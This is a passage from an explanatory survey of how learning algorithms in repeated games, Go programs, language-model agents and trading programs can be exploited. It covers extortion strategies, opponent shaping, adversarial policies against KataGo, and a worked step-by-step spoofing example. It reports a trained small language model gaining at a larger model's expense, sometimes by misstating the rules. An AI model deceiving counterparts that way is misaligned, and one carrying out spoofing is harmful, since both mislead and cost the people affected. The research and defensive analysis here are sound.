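Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study games like this one, as well as games with several stages, such as poker. Swap regret is ambiguous in these games. Suppose a learner faces two situations and chooses between moves 0 and 1 with equal odds in each. The learner could be mixing the plans (0, 0) and (1, 1), or mixing (0, 1) and (1, 0), and replacing one plan with another has different effects in the two cases. Researchers have therefore proposed several definitions of swap regret. The strictest prevent manipulation, but researchers conjecture that no algorithm can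 satisfy them efficiently. Efficient algorithms exist for some weaker definitions, but it was unclear how much protection those gave.

The paper introduces a measure called profile swap regret. The record of play is split into parts in which the two players' choices are independent of each other. Each part is scored by how much the learner would have gained from a best reply to the exploiter's average behaviour in that part. Profile swap regret is the lowest total score over all such splits. For the buyer in the auction, it is the same 500.

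The paper proves that a learning rule is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret per round goes to zero. Calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but the paper gives efficient algorithms that keep it low. An exploiter facing these algorithms can gain a total of at most on the order of √(dT) above the Stackelberg value, where d measures the size of the game and T is the number of rounds. The bound on the average gain per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

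### Resisting steering and doing well

An exploiter can get the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, including a no-swap-regret learner. Avoiding swap regret only prevents the exploiter from getting more than that. In the earlier game where the exploiter mixes U and D, a no-swap-regret learner averages about 7.8 a round and the exploiter about 14. If both players settled on U and L, the learner would get 10 and the exploiter 6.

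When both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one of them could often earn more by switching to its best fixed strategy. Brown and colleagues prove this for almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of single actions that are best replies to each other. A player can gain by switching unless it already gets its Stackelberg value. In a typical game, only one outcome gives a player this value, and in that outcome the other player uses a single action. So if the same outcome gives both players their Stackelberg values, both are using single actions, and the outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception, because neither player can gain by switching even when there is no pure Nash equilibrium. The paper also describes games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent can gain, and never loses, by using an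 algorithm with only the weaker no-regret guarantee.

It is therefore not obvious which rule a learner should choose. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by their menus. A rule's menu is the set of long-run outcomes that an exploiter can bring about against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. In the game with Top and Bottom, a mean-based learner's menu includes an outcome with half the rounds at Top and Left and half at Bottom and Right, but a no-swap-regret learner's menu does not. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so in the long run an exploiter can do equally well against any of them.

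One rule Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well for the learner against every possible exploiter and substantially better against at least one. The paper proves that in some games, other rules dominate multiplicative weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader. No rule dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm, but infinitely many other rules are undominated too. In many cases, one of these other rules, rather than a no-swap-regret algorithm, dominates multiplicative weights.

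A longer menu can benefit the learner because the exploiter may pick an outcome that suits both of them. This happens in the employment problems where both employer and worker gain from a contract that changes over time. A learner that knows something about its opponent can make use of this. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) suppose the learner knows which payoffs its opponent might have and how likely each is. They show how to efficiently construct the best no-regret rule for that learner. In effect, the rule offers each type of opponent a particular outcome and switches to no-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it. A learner that knows nothing about its opponent's payoffs has no basis for designing such offers, so no-swap-regret play is a sensible default.

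### Several learners at once

The discussion so far covers a single learner, but Collina and colleagues show that several learners can be manipulated as a group even when each has no swap regret.

In their example, an exploiter and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the exploiter, and the exploiter earns 1 if the learners differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of choosing 1, but they draw their choices independently. The chance that they differ is

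2p(1 − p)

which is highest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. The exploiter therefore wants to keep both learners undecided.

It can do this by alternating between 0 and 1. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learning rate is 0.01, as in the paper's version of the algorithm. Neither choice is ever more than one round ahead, so p stays within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, and the exploiter earns almost exactly 0.5 a round.

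No fixed strategy does as well. If the exploiter tosses a fair coin in each round, one side will typically be about 100 ahead by the end. Both learners then choose that side about 62% of the time, so they choose different sides in only 47% of rounds. Over the whole game, the exploiter averages roughly 0.484 a round. A biased coin does worse because one side pulls ahead faster. The gap doesn't close in longer games, since the learning rate falls at the same pace as the typical lead grows. The paper proves a much smaller gap, about 0.00001 a round, but it is also permanent.

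Each learner's guarantee does not prevent this because the exploiter's payoff depends on the pair of actions, while a learner's swap regret measures only the effect of changing its own. The example shows that joint manipulation is possible, but the learners lose almost nothing by it. They match the exploiter about half the time whether it alternates or tosses a coin, though they could have matched the alternating exploiter every time by noticing the pattern.

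If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single player, and the result for one learner would protect them. But the paper's motivating case is a group of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner may try to manipulate them. Competing sellers may not trust one another, and regulations often restrict what they can share.

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the learners jointly without shared randomness. The learners agree on the procedure in advance and know one another's payoffs, but they don't need to know the exploiter's. The procedure is designed to reach outcomes in which the learners' choices form a Nash equilibrium among themselves, given what the exploiter is doing. It tracks how far play is from such outcomes. Each round, it constructs an imaginary game in which the exploiter's payoff comes from increasing this distance, computes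 a Nash equilibrium of that game, and assigns each learner its strategy from that equilibrium. After T rounds, the distance is at most √(2/T). In an extended version, a learner that detects others departing from the procedure switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm.

The main drawback is that the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for large games, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. The paper proves that joint protection cannot avoid this difficulty in general. The proof starts with two learners playing any two-player game and adds an exploiter whose payoff is the amount one of the learners could gain by switching actions. If the learners hold the exploiter's average payoff close to zero, then in some rounds neither can gain much by switching, so they are close to a Nash equilibrium. An efficient method of joint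 protection would therefore also find equilibria efficiently. This is less of a problem in games with few actions, where equilibria are quick to compute. Efficient protection also already exists for several bidders in repeated auctions of a single item.

### How hard it is to plan against a learner

Exploiters face computational limits too. Assos and colleagues, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, showed that finding a near-optimal plan against a mean-based learner is computationally hard in general. Planning is easiest against no-swap-regret learners, the hardest kind to manipulate. Against them, the best fixed strategy is as good as any other in the long run, and an exploiter who knows the payoffs can find it quickly by solving a few small linear programs.

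Zero-sum games are also easy for the exploiter, even when the learner is mean-based. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the exploiter doesn't have to plan ahead and can simply work out the learner's current odds in each round and play the best reply to them. This always earns at least the value of the game over all rounds, and no plan can earn more than that total plus the learner's total regret. In the matching pennies example with a regret of 100, the simple method earns at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the best possible plan earns at most 5,100.

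The exploiter can earn more than the value of the game only because the learner takes time to abandon bad actions and responds with a delay when the exploiter changes its play. With a learning rate of 1/√T, the gains from both grow in proportion to √T over T rounds, so they become negligible per round as T grows. In general games, the exploiter's gains are not capped in this way.

Even in those games, an exploiter can settle for a plan that is not near-optimal but still earns a lot. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis define a plan as near-optimal if it earns within a fixed amount per round of the best plan, and this amount is at most 1/48 of the exploiter's highest possible payoff. Their proof also relies on exact payoffs, and they leave open whether the problem remains hard if the payoffs change slightly at random.

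In practice, an exploiter faces one particular game, and testing a plan is much easier than finding the best one. If the exploiter knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, it can try thousands of plans on a copy of the learner and keep the most profitable. An exploiter who doesn't know the rule can still experiment on the learner itself, though it bears the losses from plans that fail. Assos and colleagues' list of special cases with efficient solutions also includes persuasion, where one side chooses what information to reveal, and learners with short memories.

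## How agents learn to exploit a particular opponent

The plans described so far assume that the exploiter knows the learner's payoffs and usually what kind of learning rule it uses. An exploiter that doesn't know the rule can instead play a strategy that works against any opponent trying to raise its own score, practise against learners until it finds out how to steer them, or train against a frozen copy of the opponent it wants to beat.

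### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A learner facing a fixed mix of the two moves should always defect, so an opponent who commits to such a mix can earn at most 1, which is the Stackelberg value.

An exploiter that reacts to the previous round can do much better. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that it can force a fixed relation between the two long-run average scores:

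exploiter's score − 1 = χ × (learner's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ = 3, the exploiter's gain over mutual defection is three times the learner's, whatever the learner does. One strategy that achieves this is below.

| Previous round | Chance that the exploiter cooperates next | Change from its previous move | (Exploiter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1) |
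|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the exploiter cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, a previous move counts as 1 if the exploiter cooperated and 0 if it defected. Over a long game these changes average zero, because the exploiter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change next to it, so the last column also averages zero, which is the relation above. The argument holds for any learner, including one that has a long memory or changes its strategy at any time. Press and Dyson found these strategies by setting a determinant to zero, so they call them zero-determinant strategies.

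| Learner's behaviour | Exploiter's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The learner can raise its own score only by raising the exploiter's three times as fast. If it keeps improving, it ends up near 1.91 while the exploiter gets 3.73. In Press and Dyson's simulations where the exploiter's score rose five times as fast, a learner that improved its strategy in small steps always reached the highest score it could get, 1.59, while the exploiter got 3.94. They did not prove that this happens in every case.

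The exploiter needs to know the payoffs but not how the learner searches for improvements. The exploitation works only if the learner judges its strategies by their long-run results. A mean-based algorithm such as multiplicative weights instead compares its two moves while holding the exploiter's moves fixed. Defecting then looks better by at least 1 in every round, so the algorithm learns to defect and both players earn about 1.

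### Refusing extortion

A learner that realizes it is being exploited can refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. With a factor of 3, switching from full cooperation to constant defection lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 a round and the exploiter's by 2.73. Refusal makes sense only if the exploiter might respond by demanding less. If the exploiter has fixed its strategy and will not respond, the learner does best to cooperate.

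Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify fixed strategies that a learner can commit to so that extortion backfires on an exploiter that adapts. One kind ensures that the learner always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by, for example, twice as much as the exploiter does. Against this strategy, an exploiter demanding a factor of 3 gets 2.2 and the learner gets 1.4. If the exploiter lowers its factor to 1, which means equal scores, both get 3.

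People often refuse to give in to extortion too. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but lost much of their own payoff because the humans cooperated much less. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports another experiment, in which extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since people have less reason to punish an opponent that they don't expect to respond.

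Extortion also does poorly in large populations where successful strategies spread. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting and earn 1 each, but a player that always cooperates earns 1.91 against an extortioner. The cooperator's strategy therefore spreads when nearly everyone else is an extortioner. Extortioners might do better if they could recognise their opponents, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

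### Shaping the opponent's next update

An extortioner plays one fixed strategy and waits for the learner to adapt. In opponent shaping, the exploiter accounts for how its own behaviour changes the learner's updates. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first well-known method of this kind.

Each agent's behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which are θ₁ for the exploiter and θ₂ for the learner. Their expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂. A naive learner changes its parameters by a small step in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other agent stayed the same. LOLA predicts this step and adjusts the exploiter's parameters to raise its payoff after the learner has taken it:

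change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the naive update. The second term combines how much the exploiter gains from a change in the learner, ∇₂V₁, with how the exploiter's behaviour alters the learner's next step, ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Suppose each agent has a single parameter, its generosity, which is x for the exploiter and y for the learner. The exploiter's payoff is V₁ = 3y − x, and the learner's is V₂ = xy − y²/2. A naive agent in the exploiter's position would lower x, because each unit of its own generosity lowers its payoff by 1. But the learner does best by matching x, so a higher x pushes y up. With η = 0.5, the LOLA update to x is δ × (−1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1), or 0.5δ, so the exploiter raises x. The learner also benefits in this example, but with other payoffs the same formula can lead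 to exploitation.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners usually learned to defect. Two LOLA agents cooperated because they learned something close to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. A LOLA agent also earned more than a naive learner.

The basic version of LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, although Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that infers the parameters from behaviour. LOLA also looks only one step ahead and assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly attributes LOLA's failures to agents that act on the assumption that their opponent will respond.

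### Shaping without seeing inside the opponent

A later method, M-FOS, treats a long stretch of the learner's training as a single game. The learner updates between episodes, and the exploiter tries to maximize its own total reward across all episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find strategies that give up reward in an early episode to gain more later, without any formula for the learner's updates. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that the standard version of M-FOS still observes both players' current strategies in simple games. SHAPER, the successor to M-FOS, acts only on its own history of play.

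Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models for the experiments in which one copy of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, beat another at matching pennies. The learner updated after every 20-round episode, and the exploiter only after five episodes. The exploiter's prompt contained the moves from the last round and a count of how often each outcome had occurred before.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners defected and earned 1.00 a round each. Against a naive learner, the exploiter earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10. The exploiter first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. An extortioner with a fixed strategy has to leave a self-improving learner with more than that, but this exploiter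 left it with less by taking advantage of how slowly it adjusted.

In Chicken, a player gains by going straight if the other swerves, but they crash if neither does. The exploiter earned 2.98 and the learner 1.01, while two naive learners averaged 2.00 each. The exploiter also succeeded in all three games against learners that started with different habits. Giving a naive learner a summary of play did not have the same effect, so the longer training horizon mattered. In all of these experiments, the model had only two moves to choose from.

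Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a rule for updating the exploiter's strategy after each match, based on how the match went. The network has no access to the opponent's parameters, strategy, payoffs or learning rule during play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter and a naive learner each began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the exploiter in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the exploiter using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the exploiter had induced cooperation by changing its strategy over time.

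This exploiter had practised extensively against naive learners, so it still had experience with the type of opponent it would face. The method was also limited in a more complex game on a grid, where the discovered rule behaved like an ordinary learning algorithm and came third out of five.

Many language-model agents don't update their parameters during use, but they adapt to what has happened so far in a conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of adaptation in small sequence models in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained one agent against many random strategies until it could work out, within a single 100-round game, how its opponent played. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which was exploitable because it still adapted during the game.

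When Weis and colleagues trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Press and Dyson's extortioners end in mutual defection because their strategies are fixed, but these agents kept adapting. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that language models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. Responding quickly protects an agent against schedules that rely on a long memory, but may also make the agent easier to extort.

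### Training against a frozen opponent

An exploiter that can play without limit against a fixed copy of its opponent can search for weaknesses without knowing how the opponent learned. The strategy it finds is called an adversarial policy. The policy's success gives a lower limit on the opponent's exploitability, which is how much the best possible reply earns above the value of the game. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin in matching pennies has an exploitability of zero.

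In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversaries could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. KataGo plays better when it searches through more possible continuations, and at 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than any human.

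| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching 10 million steps for a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, so searching more is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

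The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. An attacker may therefore need a copy of the victim to discover a weakness but not to exploit it.

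### Defending the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

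| Defence | Success of earlier attacks | Success of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Original adversary never won | 91% at 512 search steps (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Wins in the low single digits with enough search | 81% at 512 search steps; 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | Original adversary won 2.5% at 512 search steps | 78% at 65,536 search steps |

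The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the second defence won only 4% when the program used 4,096 search steps. A different adversary achieved the 42% result, using about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring-shaped group, with variations that a human would find unimportant.

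The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, to test whether it caused the weakness. The new network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, the practice of training a program against itself. If a program plays only opponents with the same blind spot, its training does little to correct it. They conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack, but that none of their defences could withstand an attacker that keeps training.

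They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or letting the defended program keep learning while it is under attack. Lee and colleagues later tried the first idea in matching pennies, repeatedly training new exploiters against their agent and adding them to its practice opponents. After six rounds, the agent's exploitability had fallen from 0.376 to 0.144, in a game where payoffs range from −1 to 1. The agent was still exploitable, even though matching pennies is far simpler than Go.

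Language models can also have weaknesses of this kind. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. The two models exchanged messages and then divided coins that were worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the larger model's expense, sometimes by misstating the rules. The pattern held over three runs, and in a single run against GPT-5 nano. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have protected them.

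Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. It favours actions that help the opponent when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the opponent when the agent has recently done badly. A new exploiter trained against these agents learned to cooperate, because the agents punished greedy offers. Against existing greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 a round to their opponents' 30.0, whereas agents trained to maximize the joint payoff earned 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents.

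### The exploiter's own risk

A strategy that works against one opponent may fail against another. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, kept going straight. Some opponents didn't swerve either, and the resulting crashes left both methods near the bottom of the ranking.

A simple poker game shows the trade-off. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one player, the bettor, has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The bettor can bet $100 or check, which ends the betting and gives the pot to the stronger hand. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, can call by matching the $100 or fold and give up the pot. The bettor always bets with a good hand and only has to decide how often to bluff with a bad one. The table gives the caller's average result per hand.

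| Caller's response to a bet | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with half of the bad hands | Bettor always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls half the time | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Always folds | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| Always calls | $0 | $25 | $50 |

The safe strategy is to call half the time, which guarantees $25 whatever the bettor does but earns nothing extra from a bettor who never bluffs. Always folding doubles the caller's result against that bettor, but a bettor who notices can start bluffing every time and leave the caller with nothing. As a compromise, the caller can call a quarter of the time, earning $37.50 against a bettor who never bluffs and $12.50 against one who always does. Compared with always folding, this gives half the extra profit at half the risk.

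The risk depends on how sure the caller is that the bettor's habit will last. A few honest bets are weak evidence, and the bettor may have made them to mislead the caller. Manheim describes slow play, in which a player bets low on a strong hand to draw others into committing more money. Similarly, a bettor could avoid bluffing in small pots until the caller learns to fold, and then bluff in a large one.

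## False orders and traders that read the order book

A trader on a stock exchange can often mislead others for free by placing a large order and cancelling it before anyone trades against it. This is called spoofing, and it works on trading programs that have learned to predict prices from other people's orders.

### What the order book reveals

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. A trader willing to wait places a limit order, which names a price and a quantity. A trader in a hurry places a market order, which trades at once at the best price available. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. Limit orders at the same price usually trade in the order they arrived, and traders can cancel them at any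 time before they trade.

If many more shares are waiting at the best bid than at the best ask, buyers seem keener than sellers and the price is more likely to rise. A common measure of this is the imbalance:

imbalance = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number at the best ask. The imbalance is close to 1 when nearly all the shares are on the buying side, and close to −1 when nearly all are on the selling side.

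In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured how traders responded to the imbalance in six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. They call the book buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. The buy orders were smaller on average when the book was buy-heavy, but traders still bought more than three times as many shares per second. Cartea and colleagues also cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 indicators and that the imbalance is among the most important.

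A program that follows the imbalance between buy and sell orders is a naive learner if it treats orders as evidence about the price, rather than as moves by traders who know that programs read the order book. Treating orders as evidence works well as long as most of them come from traders who want them filled.

### One spoof, step by step

Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.01, with 1,000 shares waiting on each side. The spoofer owns the first 500 shares in line at the ask and wants to sell them quickly without accepting $10.00. The victim is a program that buys 500 shares whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.5.

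| Step | Shares to buy at $10.00 | Shares for sale at $10.01 | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Spoofer adds false orders to buy 4,000 shares | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Victim buys the spoofer's 500 shares | 5,000 | 500 | 0.82 |
| Spoofer cancels the false orders | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 |

The spoofer earns $5 more than it would have by selling at the best bid. The victim expected the price to rise, but most of the demand it saw has disappeared. If it sells its shares at $10.00, it loses $5. The amounts are tiny, but a program can repeat the trick thousands of times.

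The spoofer's main risk is that somebody trades against its false orders. These are queued behind genuine orders for 1,000 shares, so a small sale doesn't reach them. But if another trader sold 1,500 shares before the spoofer cancelled its orders, the spoofer would have to buy 500 shares it didn't want. It therefore has to cancel quickly. It also has to know that other programs follow the imbalance, but it doesn't need to know their formulas.

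The spoofer also doesn't have to build up a record first, unlike the seller in the repeated auction, who gave items away to do so. The victim has already learned from other traders' sincere orders that the imbalance predicts prices.

In Cartea and colleagues' data, a sell order for Intel shares at the best ask had a 13.8% chance of trading within five seconds when the order book was neutral and a 23.5% chance when it was buy-heavy. These are averages over ordinary trading, but a spoofer could get a similar increase by placing false buy orders if other traders respond to them as they do to real ones.

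### The Sarao and JPMorgan cases

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US law has banned spoofing in futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders cancel most of their orders too, so a case depends on proving intent.

The best-known defendant is Navinder Sarao, a British trader of E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. In 2016 he pleaded guilty in the United States to spoofing and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, obtained a penalty of $25.7 million and the return of $12.9 million in gains.

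Sarao had used the program on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The CFTC alleged that he had put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market for over two hours before the steepest fall, and that this contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. But the 2010 report on the crash by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not mention him. It emphasized another trader's program, which was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion in a market with few willing buyers. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the crash from order data and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. He had also used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. His orders may have made a fragile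 market slightly worse, but there is only weak evidence that they were decisive.

The JPMorgan case is a better guide to what spoofing costs other traders. In September 2020, the CFTC ordered the bank to pay $920 million because its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The total consisted of a $436 million penalty, $172 million in surrendered gains and $312 million in compensation for other traders' losses, so the official estimate of the harm was nearly twice the bank's gain. Byrd (2022) reports in *Learning Not to Spoof* that the settlement was a record and that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020.

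Large enough fines can make spoofing unprofitable. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models a trader who weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine. The trader spoofs less as the fine rises and eventually stops. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If each spoof earns $5 and regulators punish one in 10,000, the fine for each one punished has to exceed $50,000.

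### Who loses in simulated markets

Public order data don't show who placed each order, so researchers mostly use simulations to study who gains and loses. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one spoofer over 10,000 time steps. The asset's underlying value fluctuates, and each trader sees only a noisy estimate of it. Some traders ignore the order book and set prices from their own estimates. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade.

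Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, used a similar rule that counts units of the asset. For a buy order at price p, it is

estimated chance of trading = (E + S) / (E + S + N)

Here E is the number of units in executed buy orders at p or less, S is the number in sell orders at p or less, and N is the number in unexecuted buy orders at p or more. Suppose a trader remembers orders for which E + S is 6 and N is 4, so it estimates the chance at 60%. If a spoofer adds a false buy order for 200 units at or just above this price, the estimate drops to 6/210, or about 3%, and the trader concludes that it has to offer more.

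In Wang and colleagues' market, the spoofer kept a false buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, in a book that otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. This raised prices, as the spoofer intended. With 28 traders, those who read the book lost a combined 184 points on average, while those who ignored it gained 19. With 65 traders, the readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. These losses were about 1% or less of the total gains from trade.

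The spoofer made no trades in that experiment. In a separate test, it bought one unit, spoofed to raise the price and then sold. Spoofing increased its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. These gains were consistent but small, partly because the spoofer traded only one unit.

Byrd simulated a larger market with 500 traders that priced the asset at random around their own valuations and 500 value traders that bought when the price was below their valuation and sold when it was above. Another 10 fast traders predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd added a hand-written spoofing program and ran 1,160 simulated days, including 200 in which the program left out the false orders. The table shows average daily profits per trader. The figures without spoofing come from a later 100-day run in which a different honest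 program replaced the spoofer.

| Trader | Without spoofing | With spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd's program | $517 | $88,985 |
| Fastest order-book reader | $1,985 | −$15,494 |
| Each of the other nine readers | −$1,654 | −$267,769 |
| Each value trader | −$30 | $1,011 |
| Each random trader | $55 | $3,661 |

Multiplying by the number of traders gives a total loss of about $2.43 million a day for the ten readers. Of this, the random traders gained $1.83 million, the value traders $0.51 million, and the spoofer only $0.09 million, less than 4%. The spoofer misled the readers into trading at bad prices, and most of the benefit went to whoever happened to be on the other side of those trades.

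Nearly all of the slower traders' gain must have come from mistakes the order-book readers made once spoofing began. Byrd suggests that the slower traders gained because the readers had been exploiting them and no longer could. But without spoofing, a value trader lost only $30 a day and a random trader made a small profit, so an end to that exploitation could not have earned them thousands of dollars.

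Spoofing directly harms the owners of book-reading programs, which are often fast and sophisticated, rather than slower traders. It can also reduce traders' combined gains. Byrd counts only money, so one trader's loss is always another's gain. Wang and colleagues also count how much each trader values holding the asset. In their smaller market, the book readers lost almost ten times as much as the other traders gained, because distorted prices prevented some worthwhile trades and left some units with traders who valued them less.

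The damage also depends on the market. In simulations, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *The Effect of Liquidity*) found that spoofing was much less profitable and much less harmful to others in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily buy and sell without moving the price. An earlier study of the Korea Exchange, which Cartea and colleagues cite, used records that identified individual traders. It found that spoofing earned substantial extra profits and tended to target smaller companies with volatile share prices.

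### Can a learning program discover spoofing?

A program that learns by trial and error might start to spoof without anyone intending it. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is an early study of this possibility. Its simulated trader moves through a small grid of possible portfolios towards a target. A lack of willing sellers blocks one cell, and spoofing can move the blockage elsewhere. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most positions and shortened one route from four steps to two. Honest trading became optimal everywhere when fines raised the cost of spoofing from 1 to 4.53, but not when the chance that a spoof would work was reduced to 50%, or even 10%.

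However, the grid model gave the trader spoofing as a ready-made action with a built-in effect, a criticism that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. The model therefore shows when spoofing is profitable, but not whether a program would invent it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo found that a learner can discover for itself how to manipulate prices with real trades, though not when prices are very volatile.

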